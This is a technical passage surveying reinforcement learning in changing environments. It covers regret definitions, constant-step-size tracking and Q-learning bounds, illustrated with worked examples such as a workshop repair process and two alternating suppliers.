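If an agent knows the Dirichlet parameters and can tell when a row changes, its first try of a new row halves the squared error of its estimates on average, and nine tries remove 90 percent of it. An η of 0.001 would leave this agent plenty of time, but at 0.01 most rows would change before it knew them well. A real agent has less time than the table suggests, because it doesn't know when rows change and, if it is competent, spends most of its steps on the actions that look best. An action that it tries once in 1,000 steps gets ten tries per row lifetime if η is 0.0001, and only one if η is 0.001.

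The agent also has to travel to a state before it can try anything there. The diameter, $D$, measures how long this can take. For each pair of states, some policy gets from the first to the second in the fewest steps on average, and the diameter is the largest of these averages. In the four-state example, the slowest journey before the redraw was from right to left. It took 5.33 steps on average: 3.33 to reach the goal, one to the hub and one to left. After the redraw, the slowest journey was from left to right and took 12 steps on average.

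A row lifetime of 10,000 steps allows more than 800 journeys of 12 steps, but only ten journeys in an environment with a diameter of 1,000. The same η can therefore be slow in a small environment and far too fast in a large one. Both Ortner et al. and Cheung et al. assume an upper limit on the diameter that holds at every step. Random redraws don't guarantee such a limit, because a row's probabilities can be arbitrarily close to zero.

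Riemer, Raparthy and colleagues (2021), in *Continual Learning In Environments With Polynomial Mixing Times*, use a related measure, the mixing time, which is roughly how long an agent has to follow a policy before its starting state stops mattering. They note that the mixing time of the best policy limits how fast any algorithm can learn. In their setting, tasks are regions of one large fixed process, and they prove that mixing times grow at least as a power of the number of states when such processes are scaled up. They also found this kind of growth in experiments on Atari games as they increased the number of tasks and the time between task switches.

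Slow switching therefore has a drawback that row lifetimes don't show. Longer tasks help an agent that only has to do well on the current task, but they slow down one that has to learn how well a policy does across all tasks, because it must wait through many switches.

### The two extremes

If η is 0, the initial rows last forever. Both $L$ and $V$ are zero, and Q-learning can converge as Watkins and Dayan proved.

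If η is 1, every row is new at every step, so the agent has nothing useful to learn. $L$ is as large as it can be, and the transition part of $V$ grows by nearly 2 per step. Yet a fresh row averages 0.1 for every state, so the transitions the agent experiences are exactly those of a fixed process in which every row is (0.1, 0.1, …, 0.1).

*A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2023) builds an argument on this kind of ambiguity. In one example, an agent chooses between two coins and earns 1 for heads. The first coin lands heads 80 percent of the time. The second always gives the same result, but at each step, with probability $q$, a new coin replaces it that is equally likely to be all heads or all tails. If $q$ is 1, the second coin behaves like a fair coin. If we model the replacements, its mean reward switches between 0 and 1 on about half of all steps, so $V$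 is about $T/2$. But $V$ is zero if we model it as one fair coin, because the mean reward is then always 1/2.

So $L$ and $V$ depend on how we describe the environment, even when the agent's experience is the same. The description also affects dynamic regret. Someone who knew each new coin in advance would earn 0.9 per step, while the best possible agent earns 0.8 by always choosing the first coin. Liu and colleagues object that dynamic regret counts this difference as a loss of 0.1 per step, even though no agent could do better.

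### What a learner converges to when the modes are hidden

Suppose that an agent faces hidden modes and simply ignores them, running an ordinary learning method with a shrinking step size. Amiri and Magnússon (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning in Switching Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, argue that its estimates still converge, to the values of a fixed process that averages the modes:

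$$\bar P(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_e w_e\, P_e(s' \mid s,a)$$

The weight $w_e$ is the long-run share of time the process spends in mode $e$. Rewards are averaged in the same way. Amiri and Magnússon state the result for Q-learning and temporal-difference learning, which estimates the value of a fixed policy using a similar update without the maximum.

They assume a finite number of modes, with switches that follow a fixed Markov chain. The chain must be able to reach every mode from every other and must not be periodic, and the same must hold for the states within each mode under the policy in question. The step sizes must meet the same conditions as in Watkins and Dayan's proof. For Q-learning, the agent must also follow a fixed exploratory policy and encounter every combination of state, action and mode infinitely often.

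The formula is wrong when modes persist. In their proof, Amiri and Magnússon treat the next state as independent of the next mode. But a failed repair is evidence that the parts are faulty, and if they are, the parts at the next step will probably be faulty too. The workshop meets all the conditions for temporal-difference learning, so it can test the formula. The supply is genuine half the time, and the averaged process has a repair success rate of 0.425. With a discount factor of 0.9, the formula gives the repairing policy a value of 7.3 from the sound state. The correct value, averaged over the two modes, is 6.4.

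The operator's estimate for the sound state would converge to 6.1, not 7.3. The machine spends much more time worn when the parts are faulty, so 79 percent of the operator's repairs use faulty parts, and only 21 percent of all repairs succeed. The formula does hold if each step's mode is drawn independently, or if the modes differ only in their rewards. The learner's estimates can also end up near the formula's values in other cases, as Amiri and Magnússon found in a simulated wireless link with 11 states, 11 actions and 4 hidden channel conditions.

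There is better support for the broader idea that a learner which ignores hidden information converges to the values of some averaged process. *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markovian Environments* (2022) proves that Q-learning converges to the solution for an averaged transition kernel, provided the process settles into stable long-run frequencies. *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments* (2023) also proves convergence under a similar condition. In the workshop, the right weight for each mode, given a state and action, is that mode's share of the steps on which the agent takes that action in that state. The weights, and therefore the averaged process, depend on the agent's behavior as well as the environment.

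An agent that could infer the mode would do better than one that learned only the average. Always repairing a worn machine earns 0.51 per step in the long run, and never repairing earns 0.5. An operator who always knew which parts were in stock and repaired only with genuine ones would earn 0.66. *Non-Stationary Latent Bandits* (2020) similarly compares a bandit agent with the best action for the current hidden state.

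Inferring the mode can capture only part of this gain, because gathering evidence means giving up some reward. If the operator starts out thinking faulty and genuine parts are equally likely, one failed repair raises the probability of faulty parts to 83 percent, and a second raises it to about 96 percent. But an operator who then stops repairing gets no more evidence about the parts, and must occasionally sacrifice reward to check whether genuine ones have returned.

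Amiri and Magnússon doubt that the mode can be inferred at all. They prove that in the worst case, where the modes have identical transition probabilities, no method can identify the mode better than random guessing. In that case the agent's states and actions give no information about the mode, but knowing the mode wouldn't help predict the next state either. The proof has little bearing on the workshop or the traffic lights of Choi and colleagues, where the modes produce visibly different behaviour.

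With redrawn rows, the hidden mode is the whole set of current rows, and ignoring it would do much more harm. If an agent explored at random and averaged everything it had ever seen, the three actions in each state would end up with the same average row, by symmetry, so the agent would have no reason to prefer one action to another, however small η was.

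## What counts as doing well when the best policy keeps moving?

When the rows are redrawn, an agent that averages over its whole history does badly, but in the long run so does every fixed policy. Whether the agent counts as failing therefore depends on what it is compared with. Researchers usually measure regret, which is how much less reward the agent earns than a comparator, an imaginary agent with information the real one lacks.

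### Four measures on one example

Suppose the workshop operator orders one part at each step, for 1,000 steps, from one of two suppliers, North and South. At any time, one supplier sends only good parts, which earn a reward of 1, and the other sends only duds, which earn 0. North starts as the good supplier, and the two swap roles every 100 orders.

Let $r_t(a)$ be the reward for action $a$ at step $t$, and $a_t$ the action the operator takes. Three kinds of regret differ in where the maximum goes and which steps count:

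$$\text{static regret} = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a_t)$$

$$\text{dynamic regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max_a r_t(a) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a_t)$$

$$\text{interval regret on } I = \max_a \sum_{t \in I} r_t(a) - \sum_{t \in I} r_t(a_t)$$

Static regret compares the learner with the best single action for the whole run, while dynamic regret compares it with the best action at each step. Interval regret uses the best single action over a stretch of consecutive steps, $I$, and a good learner has to keep this regret low on every stretch.

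| Operator | Average reward | Static regret | Dynamic regret | Highest interval regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always orders from North | 0.5 | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| Tosses a coin for each order (expected values) | 0.5 | 0 | 500 | 50 |
| Switches supplier after ten duds in a row | 0.91 | −410 | 90 | 10 |
| Switches on time, but once spends 90 orders in a row with the wrong supplier | 0.91 | −410 | 90 | 90 |

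The operator who always orders from North has zero static regret, because no fixed choice earns more, but has a dynamic regret equal to half of the available reward.

Even so, static regret, dynamic regret and average reward all rank the four operators the same way. Each kind of regret is a fixed total, 500 or 1,000, minus what the operator earned, so a higher reward always means a lower regret. The choice between static and dynamic regret matters because it sets how much an operator must earn to have zero regret. A proof that a learner's static regret per step goes to zero would be weak evidence that the learner does well here, because an operator who never leaves North achieves that too.

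Only interval regret distinguishes an operator with many short lapses from one with a single long lapse when both earn the same amount. The difference matters if a long run of failures would be especially harmful.

Murphy gives "adaptive regret" as another name for dynamic regret, but *Online Learning with Gradient-Variation Interval Regret* (2026) uses it for a form of interval regret.

### What does the comparator know?

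The suppliers are a simple case because an order has no effect on later ones. When actions have delayed consequences, "the best policy at each step" can mean several things. Cheung and colleagues define dynamic regret as

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\rho_t^* - \mathbb{E}[r_t(s_t, a_t)]\right)$$

where $\rho_t^*$ is the best long-run average reward that any policy could earn if the process stayed forever as it is at step $t$. This comparator knows the current transition probabilities and mean rewards exactly. It knows nothing about coming changes, but they never inconvenience it, because it gets credit for the long-run average immediately, without having to travel to the right states.

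Ortner and colleagues instead use the highest expected total reward that any policy could achieve over the $T$ steps from the agent's starting state, including policies that change over time. The best policy is chosen with full knowledge of how the process will change, but it still has to act in the process one step at a time.

For example, a trader earns 1 for each step spent in the same town as a market, and walking between the two towns takes ten steps. The market leaves the trader's town for ten steps and then returns. Over the 20 steps from its departure:

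- the comparator of Cheung and colleagues gets 20, because a trader could earn 1 per step in the long run wherever the market was
- a trader who knows the schedule stays put and earns 10
- a trader who always follows the best policy for the current process walks to the other town, finds the market gone, walks back and earns nothing

So knowing the current process perfectly isn't enough to match either comparator. Ortner and colleagues note that with at most $L$ changes, their definition and the one based on $\rho_t^*$ differ by an amount of order $L$ times the diameter.

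The comparator of Cheung and colleagues can also be too weak. Imagine a ferry that has to cross a river at every step and earns 1 whenever a passenger is waiting on its side. The passengers wait on the left bank at odd steps and on the right bank at even steps. If the process froze at any moment, the ferry would find a passenger only every other time, so $\rho_t^*$ is always 0.5. But a ferry that starts on the left at step 1 earns 1 every time, and its dynamic regret is negative. Cheung and colleagues prove that the best possible policy can't beat their comparator by more than

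$$4(D+1)\sqrt{(V_r + 2D\,V_p)\,T}$$

where $V_r$ and $V_p$ are the reward and transition parts of the variation budget and $D$ is the largest diameter at any step. (They assume that $T$ is at least $V_r + 2D\,V_p$.) This amount is smaller than the regret bounds they prove for their algorithms, so it doesn't undermine those bounds. For the ferry, which faces a change at every step, it is too large to say anything.

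Another version applies when the process runs in episodes of fixed length. *Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2020) compares the learner in each episode with the best policy for that episode, starting from the same state. The transition probabilities can differ from step to step within an episode, and the best policy accounts for those changes. It doesn't need to account for the next episode, which begins from a fresh starting state.

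For randomly redrawn rows, a comparator that foresees the changes is less informative, since no amount of learning could give an agent that foresight.

### When does regret per step vanish?

Suppose each swap of suppliers costs the operator ten duds, as it does for the one who switches after ten in a row. Dynamic regret is then ten times the number of changes, $L$, and the regret per step is $10L/T$. The outcome depends on how $L$ grows with $T$:

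| Steps, $T$ | Regret per step if $L = \sqrt{T}$ | Regret per step if $L = T/100$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 |

If changes become rarer over time, the operator spends an ever smaller share of the run catching up. If they keep coming at the same rate, that share stays the same, so regret persists. The same reasoning applies to gradual change, with the variation budget $V$ in place of $L$. Ortner and colleagues' regret bound grows in proportion to $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, or $(V/T)^{1/3}$ per step. The per-step bound goes to zero if $V$ grows more slowly than $T$ and stays constant if $V$ is proportional to $T$.

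A guarantee that stays constant doesn't prove that regret persists, because a better learner might beat it. For example, an operator who noticed that the suppliers swap every 100 orders could switch on time from then on, and the regret per step would go to zero even though $L$ and $V$ keep growing in proportion to $T$.

When rows are redrawn, however, the comparator can use a new row as soon as it appears, while an agent needs at least one try to learn anything about it. After some redraws, the agent therefore earns less than the comparator however well it learns, and these redraws occur at a constant rate. If η is 0.0001 and the average redraw adds 10 units of regret, regret settles at $30 \times 0.0001 \times 10 = 0.03$ per step. A better learner can lower this level but can't bring it to zero.

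### Is it enough to do well on every interval?

Dynamic regret can hide a long lapse, as it does when the operator spends 90 orders with the wrong supplier. It is harder to say whether a learner with low regret on every interval also has low dynamic regret. As late as June 2026, *Online Learning with Gradient-Variation Interval Regret* described the general relation as unclear.

Wang, Zhao and Zhou (2026) showed in *On the Relation Between Interval Regret and Dynamic Regret* that the best possible interval regret doesn't guarantee the best possible dynamic regret. Their result concerns online convex optimisation, where a learner repeatedly picks a point from a convex set, such as a disc, and then finds out the loss for that round. This setting has no states, and a choice doesn't affect later rounds.

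In this setting, the best learners keep their regret on an interval of length $|I|$ to about $\sqrt{|I|}$. The usual measure of change is $\tau$, the total distance the comparator moves. When $\tau$ is at least 1, the best achievable dynamic regret is about $\sqrt{\tau T}$. Wang and colleagues construct losses on a ball and a learner's choices for which interval regret never exceeds $\sqrt{|I|}$ but dynamic regret is at least of order $\tau^{2/5}T^{3/5}$.

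The difficulty lies in turning many local guarantees into a global one. Suppose we cut the run into $B$ equal blocks and compare the learner with one fixed point in each. The allowed regret adds up to $\sqrt{BT}$, which grows with the number of blocks. But a fixed point can't follow a comparator that moves during the block, and in the construction this adds an error of order $(\tau/B)^2\,T$, which shrinks as $B$ grows. The two terms are equal when $B$ is $\tau^{4/5}T^{1/5}$, which gives the bound above. Wang and colleagues also prove that every argument from interval guarantees alone amounts to some weighting of intervals like this, so a cleverer proof from the same guarantees wouldn't improve the bound.

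Whether the implication holds depends on the shape of the set. It holds when the learner divides its weight among a finite list of options, as Luo and Schapire showed in 2015, and Wang and colleagues extend this to all flat-sided sets with linear losses. On a flat-sided set, nearby best points for different losses share a corner or a side, so one fixed point can replace them all. On a ball, the best point moves whenever the loss changes direction. The two suppliers form a finite list, so the counterexample doesn't apply to them.

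The gap between the two dynamic regrets is also fairly small, at a factor of about $(T/\tau)^{1/10}$, or roughly 4 for a million rounds and $\tau = 1$. Earlier work showed that good interval regret makes dynamic regret per step vanish whenever $\tau$ grows more slowly than $T$, and this remains true. The result doesn't carry over directly to Markov decision processes, where an agent can't jump to the best point.

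### A comparator that knows too much

Kumar and colleagues describe comparators using a learning target, the quantity we treat the agent as learning about. A target policy specifies what the agent would do if it knew the target. Regret is the agent's expected shortfall per step relative to the target policy, and it vanishes if the agent eventually does at least as well. In the supplier example, the timetable of swaps is a fixed learning target, but if the rows are redrawn instead, there is no timetable to learn.

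Kumar and colleagues compare three targets for a simple prediction problem. An agent observes a sequence of zeros and ones in which the probability of a one is fixed but unknown. At each step, the agent states a probability for each outcome, and its reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. A completely certain forecast earns 0 if it is right, and a fifty-fifty forecast earns −0.69. The agent makes the best possible use of the outcomes it has seen.

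If the target is the unknown probability, regret vanishes quickly, with a bound of 0.0043 per step after 1,000 steps. If the target is empty, regret is zero from the start, but only because the comparator knows nothing that the agent doesn't. If the target includes all future observations, the comparator predicts everything perfectly and regret never vanishes. For the distribution that Kumar and colleagues use, it settles at about 0.60 per step. (Their own expression for this limit comes to 0.81, which can't be right, because a fifty-fifty forecast would lose only 0.69.)

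The agent in the last case has done nothing wrong. Its regret measures how random the sequence is, and no learner could reduce that regret. Wang and colleagues raise a similar concern about a common version of dynamic regret, in which the comparator picks the best point for each round's loss. When losses are noisy, this comparator fits the noise.

For prediction problems like this one, Kumar and colleagues cite a bound showing that regret per step is at most the target's entropy (the amount of information it contains) divided by $T$. A timetable contains little information, so the bound soon becomes tiny. A target that includes all the rows drawn during a run gains information with every redraw, so the bound does not approach zero as $T$ grows.

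The comparator in dynamic regret is chosen using the current rows but not advance knowledge of which transitions will happen, so it falls between these extremes. This can still be too much information, as in the earlier example of a coin replaced at every step, where no agent could know each new coin in advance.

A sensible target also depends on how much the agent can remember. In another of Kumar and colleagues' examples, the agent predicts a bit that flips at each step with a fixed, unknown probability. An agent with ample memory can learn this probability. An agent with one bit of memory can store only the latest observation, so it has to guess from its initial beliefs whether the bit will flip. If all flip probabilities are equally likely at the outset, this agent is right half the time on average, while a comparator that knows the probability is right three-quarters of the time, so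 the agent's regret persists even though the flip probability never changes.

### Average reward and the late starter

Kumar and colleagues therefore judge agents by average reward, which needs no comparator and so no choice of target:

$$\bar r = \liminf_{T\to\infty}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right]$$

The "lim inf" covers running averages that never settle. If one swings between 0.3 and 0.5 forever, the agent scores 0.3.

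Average reward alone doesn't show how much better an agent could have done. The redrawn-row environment makes up for this by scaling rewards so that the best policy for the current rows always earns about 0.5 per step. An agent that averages 0.4 therefore has a dynamic regret of about 0.1 per step.

Average reward also differs from the scores that most benchmarks report. According to *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a common score is an agent's mean performance on all tasks so far, measured after it has trained on the latest one. Suppose an agent reaches 0.9 on each of five tasks but drops to 0.2 on each old task when it moves on. Its final score is $(4 \times 0.2 + 0.9)/5 = 0.34$, although it did well on every task while that task lasted. If the old tasks never return, the score penalises the agent for losing skills it no longer needs.

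The main weakness of average reward is that no finite period affects it. Kumar and colleagues describe an agent that repeats one action for its first 10,000 steps, whatever it observes, and then behaves exactly like a good agent. In the workshop, an operator who stayed with North for the first 10,000 orders and only then began switching after ten duds would lose about 4,000 units of reward. That loss lowers the average from 0.9 to 0.86 over 100,000 orders, but only to 0.8996 over 10 million, and it has no effect in the limit.

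Kumar and colleagues reply that average reward does penalise slow learning when the environment keeps changing, because a slow learner loses reward after every change. Only waste that never recurs goes unpunished, and they argue that an agent with limited capacity can't afford even that. Their argument assumes that the agent has a finite number of internal states, counting the state of any random number generator it uses, and that more capacity always improves its average reward. It then goes as follows:

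1. To ignore its observations for exactly 10,000 steps, the agent needs at least 10,000 internal states just to keep count. If one of them came up twice in that period, the agent would be in a loop and would repeat the same action forever.
2. None of these states can come up again later, or the agent would go back to ignoring its observations.
3. After step 10,000, these states are therefore useless. Putting them to work would give the agent more capacity and so a higher average reward.

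It follows that a late starter never has the highest average reward possible for its capacity. This argument doesn't help much in practice. An agent with 100 bits of memory has about $10^{30}$ internal states, so freeing 10,000 of them would bring an improvement too small to measure. Experimenters also compare imperfect agents, and the argument gives no way to rank them. The assumption about capacity also fails in the redrawn-row environment, where extra memory soon stops helping. A simpler remedy is to measure the average over a finite run. In a simulation of 250,000 steps, a wasted start of 10,000 steps takes up 4 percent of the run and measurably lowers the average.

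### Judging an agent from where it stands

Bowling and Elelimy reject the expected sum of rewards as the main measure for continual learning because estimating it requires either restarting the world many times or assuming that an agent can always undo the effects of its past actions. They also want to replace Markov decision processes, the search for optimal policies, and benchmarks that restart after each episode.

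Their alternative is deviation regret. A deviation is a systematic change to the agent's policy, such as replacing it with one fixed policy. For each situation the agent met, we calculate how much more discounted reward it would have expected over a limited number of future steps if it had adopted the deviation from that point on. Deviation regret is the average of these differences. If it goes to zero for every deviation in some set, Bowling and Elelimy call the agent hindsight rational with respect to that set. The definition doesn't require states to recur or the world to be stationary.

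Deviation regret, like static regret, can still miss a failure to adapt. Over complete cycles of the two suppliers, the operator who always orders from North has zero deviation regret relative to always ordering from South, because each supplier is the good one half the time. Deviation regret detects this failure only if the alternatives include policies that react to recent deliveries, such as switching suppliers after a dud. Static regret would also detect it if its comparator could use such policies.

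Bowling and Elelimy concede that deviation regret can't rank agents, since each agent is judged on the situations its own actions led to. In an extreme case, an agent enters a trap where every action earns nothing. No deviation would help it from there, so its deviation regret goes to zero. Meanwhile, an agent that avoided the trap but made occasional mistakes could have positive regret forever. Bowling and Elelimy accept that leaderboards may still have to use expected discounted reward.

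## How does a learner track a moving target?

When a process keeps changing, an estimate that has settled will soon be out of date. To track a moving target, a learner therefore gives more weight to recent data and never lets its estimate settle. The main difficulty arises even in the simplest case, where the learner tracks a single number.

### One drifting number

Kumar and colleagues give the example of a thermostat whose readings differ a little from the true temperature. Let $\theta_t$ be the temperature, measured from its long-run average, and $o_t$ the reading. The temperature follows AR(1) drift:

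$$\theta_{t+1} = \phi\,\theta_t + \text{drift noise}, \qquad o_{t+1} = \theta_{t+1} + \text{observation noise}$$

Both kinds of noise average zero. Their standard deviations are $\sigma_d$ for the drift and $\sigma_o$ for the readings. The tracker keeps an estimate $m_t$ and updates it with a constant step size $\alpha$:

$$m_{t+1} = \phi\, m_t + \alpha\left(o_{t+1} - \phi\, m_t\right)$$

The learner first multiplies its old estimate by φ, because the temperature tends to move back towards its average, and then moves the estimate a fraction α of the way to the new reading. With φ = 0.9 and α = 0.35, the newest reading has a weight of 0.35, the one before it 0.20, the one before that 0.12, and so on.

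To see what the step size does, let $e_t = \theta_t - m_t$ be the error. Substituting the equations above gives

$$e_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\left(\phi\, e_t + \text{drift noise}\right) - \alpha \times \text{observation noise}$$

Each update removes a fraction α of the old error and of the latest drift, but it also lets in a fraction α of the noise in the reading. In the long run, the mean squared error settles at

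$$\frac{(1-\alpha)^2\sigma_d^2}{1-\phi^2(1-\alpha)^2} \;+\; \frac{\alpha^2\sigma_o^2}{1-\phi^2(1-\alpha)^2}$$

The left-hand term is the error from lagging behind the temperature, and the right-hand term is the error from chasing noise. Kumar and colleagues set φ to 0.9, the drift noise to 0.5 and the observation noise to 1. The formula then gives:

| Step size | Error from lag | Error from noise | Total squared error |
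|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.839 | 0.009 | 0.848 |
| 0.1 | 0.589 | 0.029 | 0.618 |
| 0.2 | 0.332 | 0.083 | 0.415 |
| 0.35 | 0.161 | 0.186 | 0.347 |
| 0.6 | 0.046 | 0.414 | 0.460 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The exact minimum is at α = 0.347. Kumar and colleagues also found a best step size of about 0.35 in simulations of 10,000 steps, averaged over 1,000 runs. If the noise is normally distributed, this tracker's long-run error of 0.347 is the lowest any method can achieve on this target.

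Suppose φ is 1, so that nothing pulls the temperature back, and the drift is small compared with the noise. The total is then roughly $\sigma_d^2/2\alpha + \alpha\sigma_o^2/2$, which is smallest when the step size is the ratio of the drift to the noise, $\alpha = \sigma_d/\sigma_o$.

### Why a shrinking step size fails

As α approaches 0, the error from noise disappears, but the error from lag rises to the variance of the temperature, $\sigma_d^2/(1-\phi^2)$, which is 1.32 in the example. The tracker's estimate then stays at the long-run average at every step, and its squared error is nearly four times the minimum.

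A step size of $1/n$ does much worse if φ is 1, because the estimate is the plain average of all readings so far and the temperature wanders further and further from that average. After 1,000 steps the expected squared error is about 83, compared with 0.39 for the best constant step size, and it keeps growing. Every schedule that meets the conditions of Watkins and Dayan's convergence proof eventually fails if the target never stops moving, because those conditions require the step sizes to shrink towards zero.

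The same calculation works for sudden redraws, because the mean squared error of a tracker with a constant step size depends only on how strongly the target's values at different times are correlated. Redraws at rate η produce the same correlations as drift with φ = 1 − η, so the best constant step size is the same for both.

For one entry of a transition row in the redrawn-row environment, the target's variance is 0.045. Each try of the action shows only whether the agent reached that state, and the variance of this noise also averages 0.045. If the agent tries the action once every $k$ steps, the best step size is

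$$\alpha = \frac{p}{1+p}, \qquad p = \sqrt{1-(1-\eta)^{2k}}$$

With one try every 30 steps, this gives 0.07 for η = 0.0001, 0.19 for η = 0.001 and 0.40 for η = 0.01. A tenfold rise in η calls for a step size two to three times as large. (A learner that knew when each redraw happened could do better by starting afresh at that moment.)

### Trackers with limited memory

Kumar and colleagues also study a tracker that cannot store its estimate exactly. They limit how much information the estimate can hold about past readings, and model the resulting rounding errors as random noise. This lets them divide the tracker's error in another way:

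- Forgetting is useful information that was in the old estimate but is in neither the new estimate nor the latest reading.
- Implasticity is useful information in the latest reading that the new estimate fails to take in.

With exact storage, this tracker forgets nothing in this sense, because the new estimate and the latest reading determine the old estimate. With rounding, a larger step size α increases forgetting and reduces implasticity, although both trends reverse slightly as α approaches 1.

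Kumar and colleagues prove that limiting a tracker's memory doesn't change its best step size. At the best step size for exact storage, the estimate already contains everything in the past readings that helps predict the next one, so the best use of limited memory is to store that same estimate as precisely as possible. In their set-up, the target has a variance of 1 and the observation noise is 0.5. Their equation gives best step sizes of 0.59, 0.47 and 0.25 for φ = 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, whatever the memory limit. The result depends on the rounding noise adjusting to the step size. If the amount of rounding noise is fixed instead, the best step size increases with that amount.

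### From one number to a table of action values

Q-learning with a constant step size applies the same kind of update to every entry in its table. But an action value is harder to track than a temperature, because its target, $r + \gamma\max_b Q(s',b)$, contains other entries of the table, which are also changing. These entries change even in a fixed process. As *Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* points out, an agent that learns while acting keeps changing its policy, and so changes the values it is trying to estimate.

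The earlier four-state example shows how delays build up. The redraw cut the left state's chance of reaching the goal from 0.9 to 0.1, which made going right the better choice at the hub. Suppose the table was correct before the redraw, the agent always picks the action with the higher value, and every round trip takes exactly its new average of 12 steps. At the hub, the estimates start at 4.96 for going left and 4.07 for going right.

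With a step size of 0.2, the agent makes nine more trips through left, or 108 steps, before it switches. The estimate at left has to fall first, and the estimate at the hub then moves only a fifth of the way to its target on each trip. With a step size of 0.1, the agent makes 14 trips before it switches.

But a step size of 0.5 takes 11 trips, which is slower than 0.2. Every stay at left ends with a successful move to the goal. With a large step size, that one success pushes the estimate for left far above its average, and the hub's estimate moves towards this inflated value on the next trip. So for action values, a larger step size can increase lag as well as noise.

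### When the process stays close to a fixed one

For action values, the oldest guarantees cover processes that change only slightly. Szita, Takács and Lörincz (2002), in *ε-MDPs*, assume that every transition row always stays within a distance ε of its version in a fixed base process. They measure this distance by the summed absolute difference, so ε can be at most 2.

Let $Q^*$ be the table of optimal action values for the base process, and $M$ the difference between its largest and smallest entries. Szita and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the largest error in the Q-learning table eventually stays within

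$$\frac{2\gamma M\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

or comes arbitrarily close to it. The proof compares the learner with an imaginary one that lives in the base process:

1. The two learners can share their random draws in such a way that they reach the same next state with probability at least 1 − ε.
2. When they reach different states, their targets differ by at most $\gamma M$, so the average difference is at most $\gamma M\varepsilon$.
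3. The factor $2/(1-\gamma)$ allows for the fact that the learner's targets use its own imperfect estimates, which lets errors feed on themselves.

The error bound is proportional to ε, so it vanishes if the process stops varying. But the bound grows quickly with the discount factor γ. It is $18M\varepsilon$ when γ is 0.9 and $198M\varepsilon$ when γ is 0.99. Once ε exceeds 0.056 in the first case, or 0.005 in the second, the bound is larger than $M$, the whole range of the values the agent is trying to learn.

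The workshop machine shows how conservative the bound is. Suppose the success rate of repairs varies between 0.75 and 0.85, so ε is 0.1. The action values range from 6.98 to 8.2, which makes $M$ 1.22 and the bound 2.2. In the worn state, repairing is better than running by only 0.22, so the theorem can't guarantee that the operator will learn to repair. Even if the success rate fell to 0.75 and stayed there, the value of repairing would drop only from 7.2 to about 7.07, and repairing would still be the better choice.

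Csáji and Monostori (2008), in *Value Function Based Reinforcement Learning in Changing Markovian Environments*, let rewards vary too, by up to δ, and allow any finite number of larger deviations early on. If rewards never exceed $r_{\max}$ in size, their bound for Q-learning is

$$\frac{4}{1-\gamma}\left[\frac{\gamma\, r_{\max}\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}\right]$$

In the newer theorem's bound, the effect of transition changes grows with the cube of $1/(1-\gamma)$, and the effect of reward changes grows with its square. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, the multiplier of ε is 3,600, although no action value can exceed 10. With these values, the older bound is at least 20 times smaller when only transitions change. The newer theorem's advantage is that it also covers other learning methods.

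Both proofs assume step sizes that shrink to zero, so they show that a learner which converges can cope with small variations around a fixed process, not that it can follow a process that moves away. The condition of Szita and colleagues keeps the process close to its base forever. Lecarpentier and Rachelson describe it as a limit on the change from one step to the next, but such a limit would allow the process to drift arbitrarily far over time. Csáji and Monostori leave slow, unlimited drift to future research. Neither theorem is useful for redrawn rows, which differ from the rows they replace by 1.65 on average.

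Csáji and Monostori's experiments are more encouraging than their bound. In one, a Q-learner scheduled a few dozen jobs on 20 machines until something unexpected happened, such as a breakdown. Continuing with the outdated action values worked much better than starting from scratch, presumably because most of the problem had stayed the same.

Another experiment used random 10-by-10 grids with a goal and ten mines. At every step, the simulation redrew the probability that the agent would move in a random direction, along with the disturbances to the costs. The learner used SARSA, a relative of Q-learning whose target uses the action the agent actually takes next. It gained an average of 55.5 per episode in undisturbed grids and 42.7 when the disturbances to the costs were as large as 50, half the reward for reaching the goal. When the probability of a random move varied between 0 and 0.5, it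 gained only 16.7.

Csáji and Monostori conclude that changes in transitions do more harm than changes in costs. But their experiment doesn't separate poor learning from a harder task, because even an agent that knew everything about the grid would hit more mines if it moved at random a quarter of the time.

### Q-learning with redrawn rows

Kumar and colleagues tested a constant step size in the redrawn-row environment. Their agent starts with every action value at zero and always takes the action with the highest value, breaking ties at random. After each step, it makes the usual Q-learning update and then adds a small constant, the optimistic boost ζ, to every entry in the table. The boost keeps raising the values of neglected actions until the agent tries them again.

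Kumar and colleagues fixed the discount factor at 0.9 and tried every combination of nine step sizes, from 0.025 to 0.8, and seven boosts, from 0.00001 to 0.01. They ran each combination 8 times for 250,000 steps and compared the average rewards in two environments with different resampling rates. They left out step sizes and boosts that shrink over time because an agent using them would eventually stop keeping up with changes in the environment.

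The best boost was larger in the environment that changed faster, as one would expect. But the best step size was 0.2 in both environments, which Kumar and colleagues call "a little surprising". The calculation for a single transition probability suggests that the best step size should rise with η.

Several explanations seem possible, though all of them are conjectures:

- The boost may already do much of the forgetting. It steadily raises the low values of neglected actions, so outdated bad news fades whatever the step size, and a faster-changing environment may mainly need a larger boost.
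- The step size also determines how quickly the agent drops a bad action after trying it again. If the step size is too small, the agent may have to try the action several times before its value falls far enough. This cost depends on the size of the noise and the rewards at least as much as on η.
- A larger step size may not reduce lag. In the example with four states, 0.2 led to a faster switch than either 0.1 or 0.5, because of the way values pass from one state to another.
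- The best step sizes may have differed by too little to notice. By the single-probability formula, doubling a small η raises the best step size by a factor of only about 1.4. The values next to 0.2 in the experiment were 0.15 and 0.3, so two somewhat different optima could both have shown up as 0.2.

Testing more values of η with more closely spaced step sizes would help settle the last point. Holding the boost fixed while varying η would test the first point.

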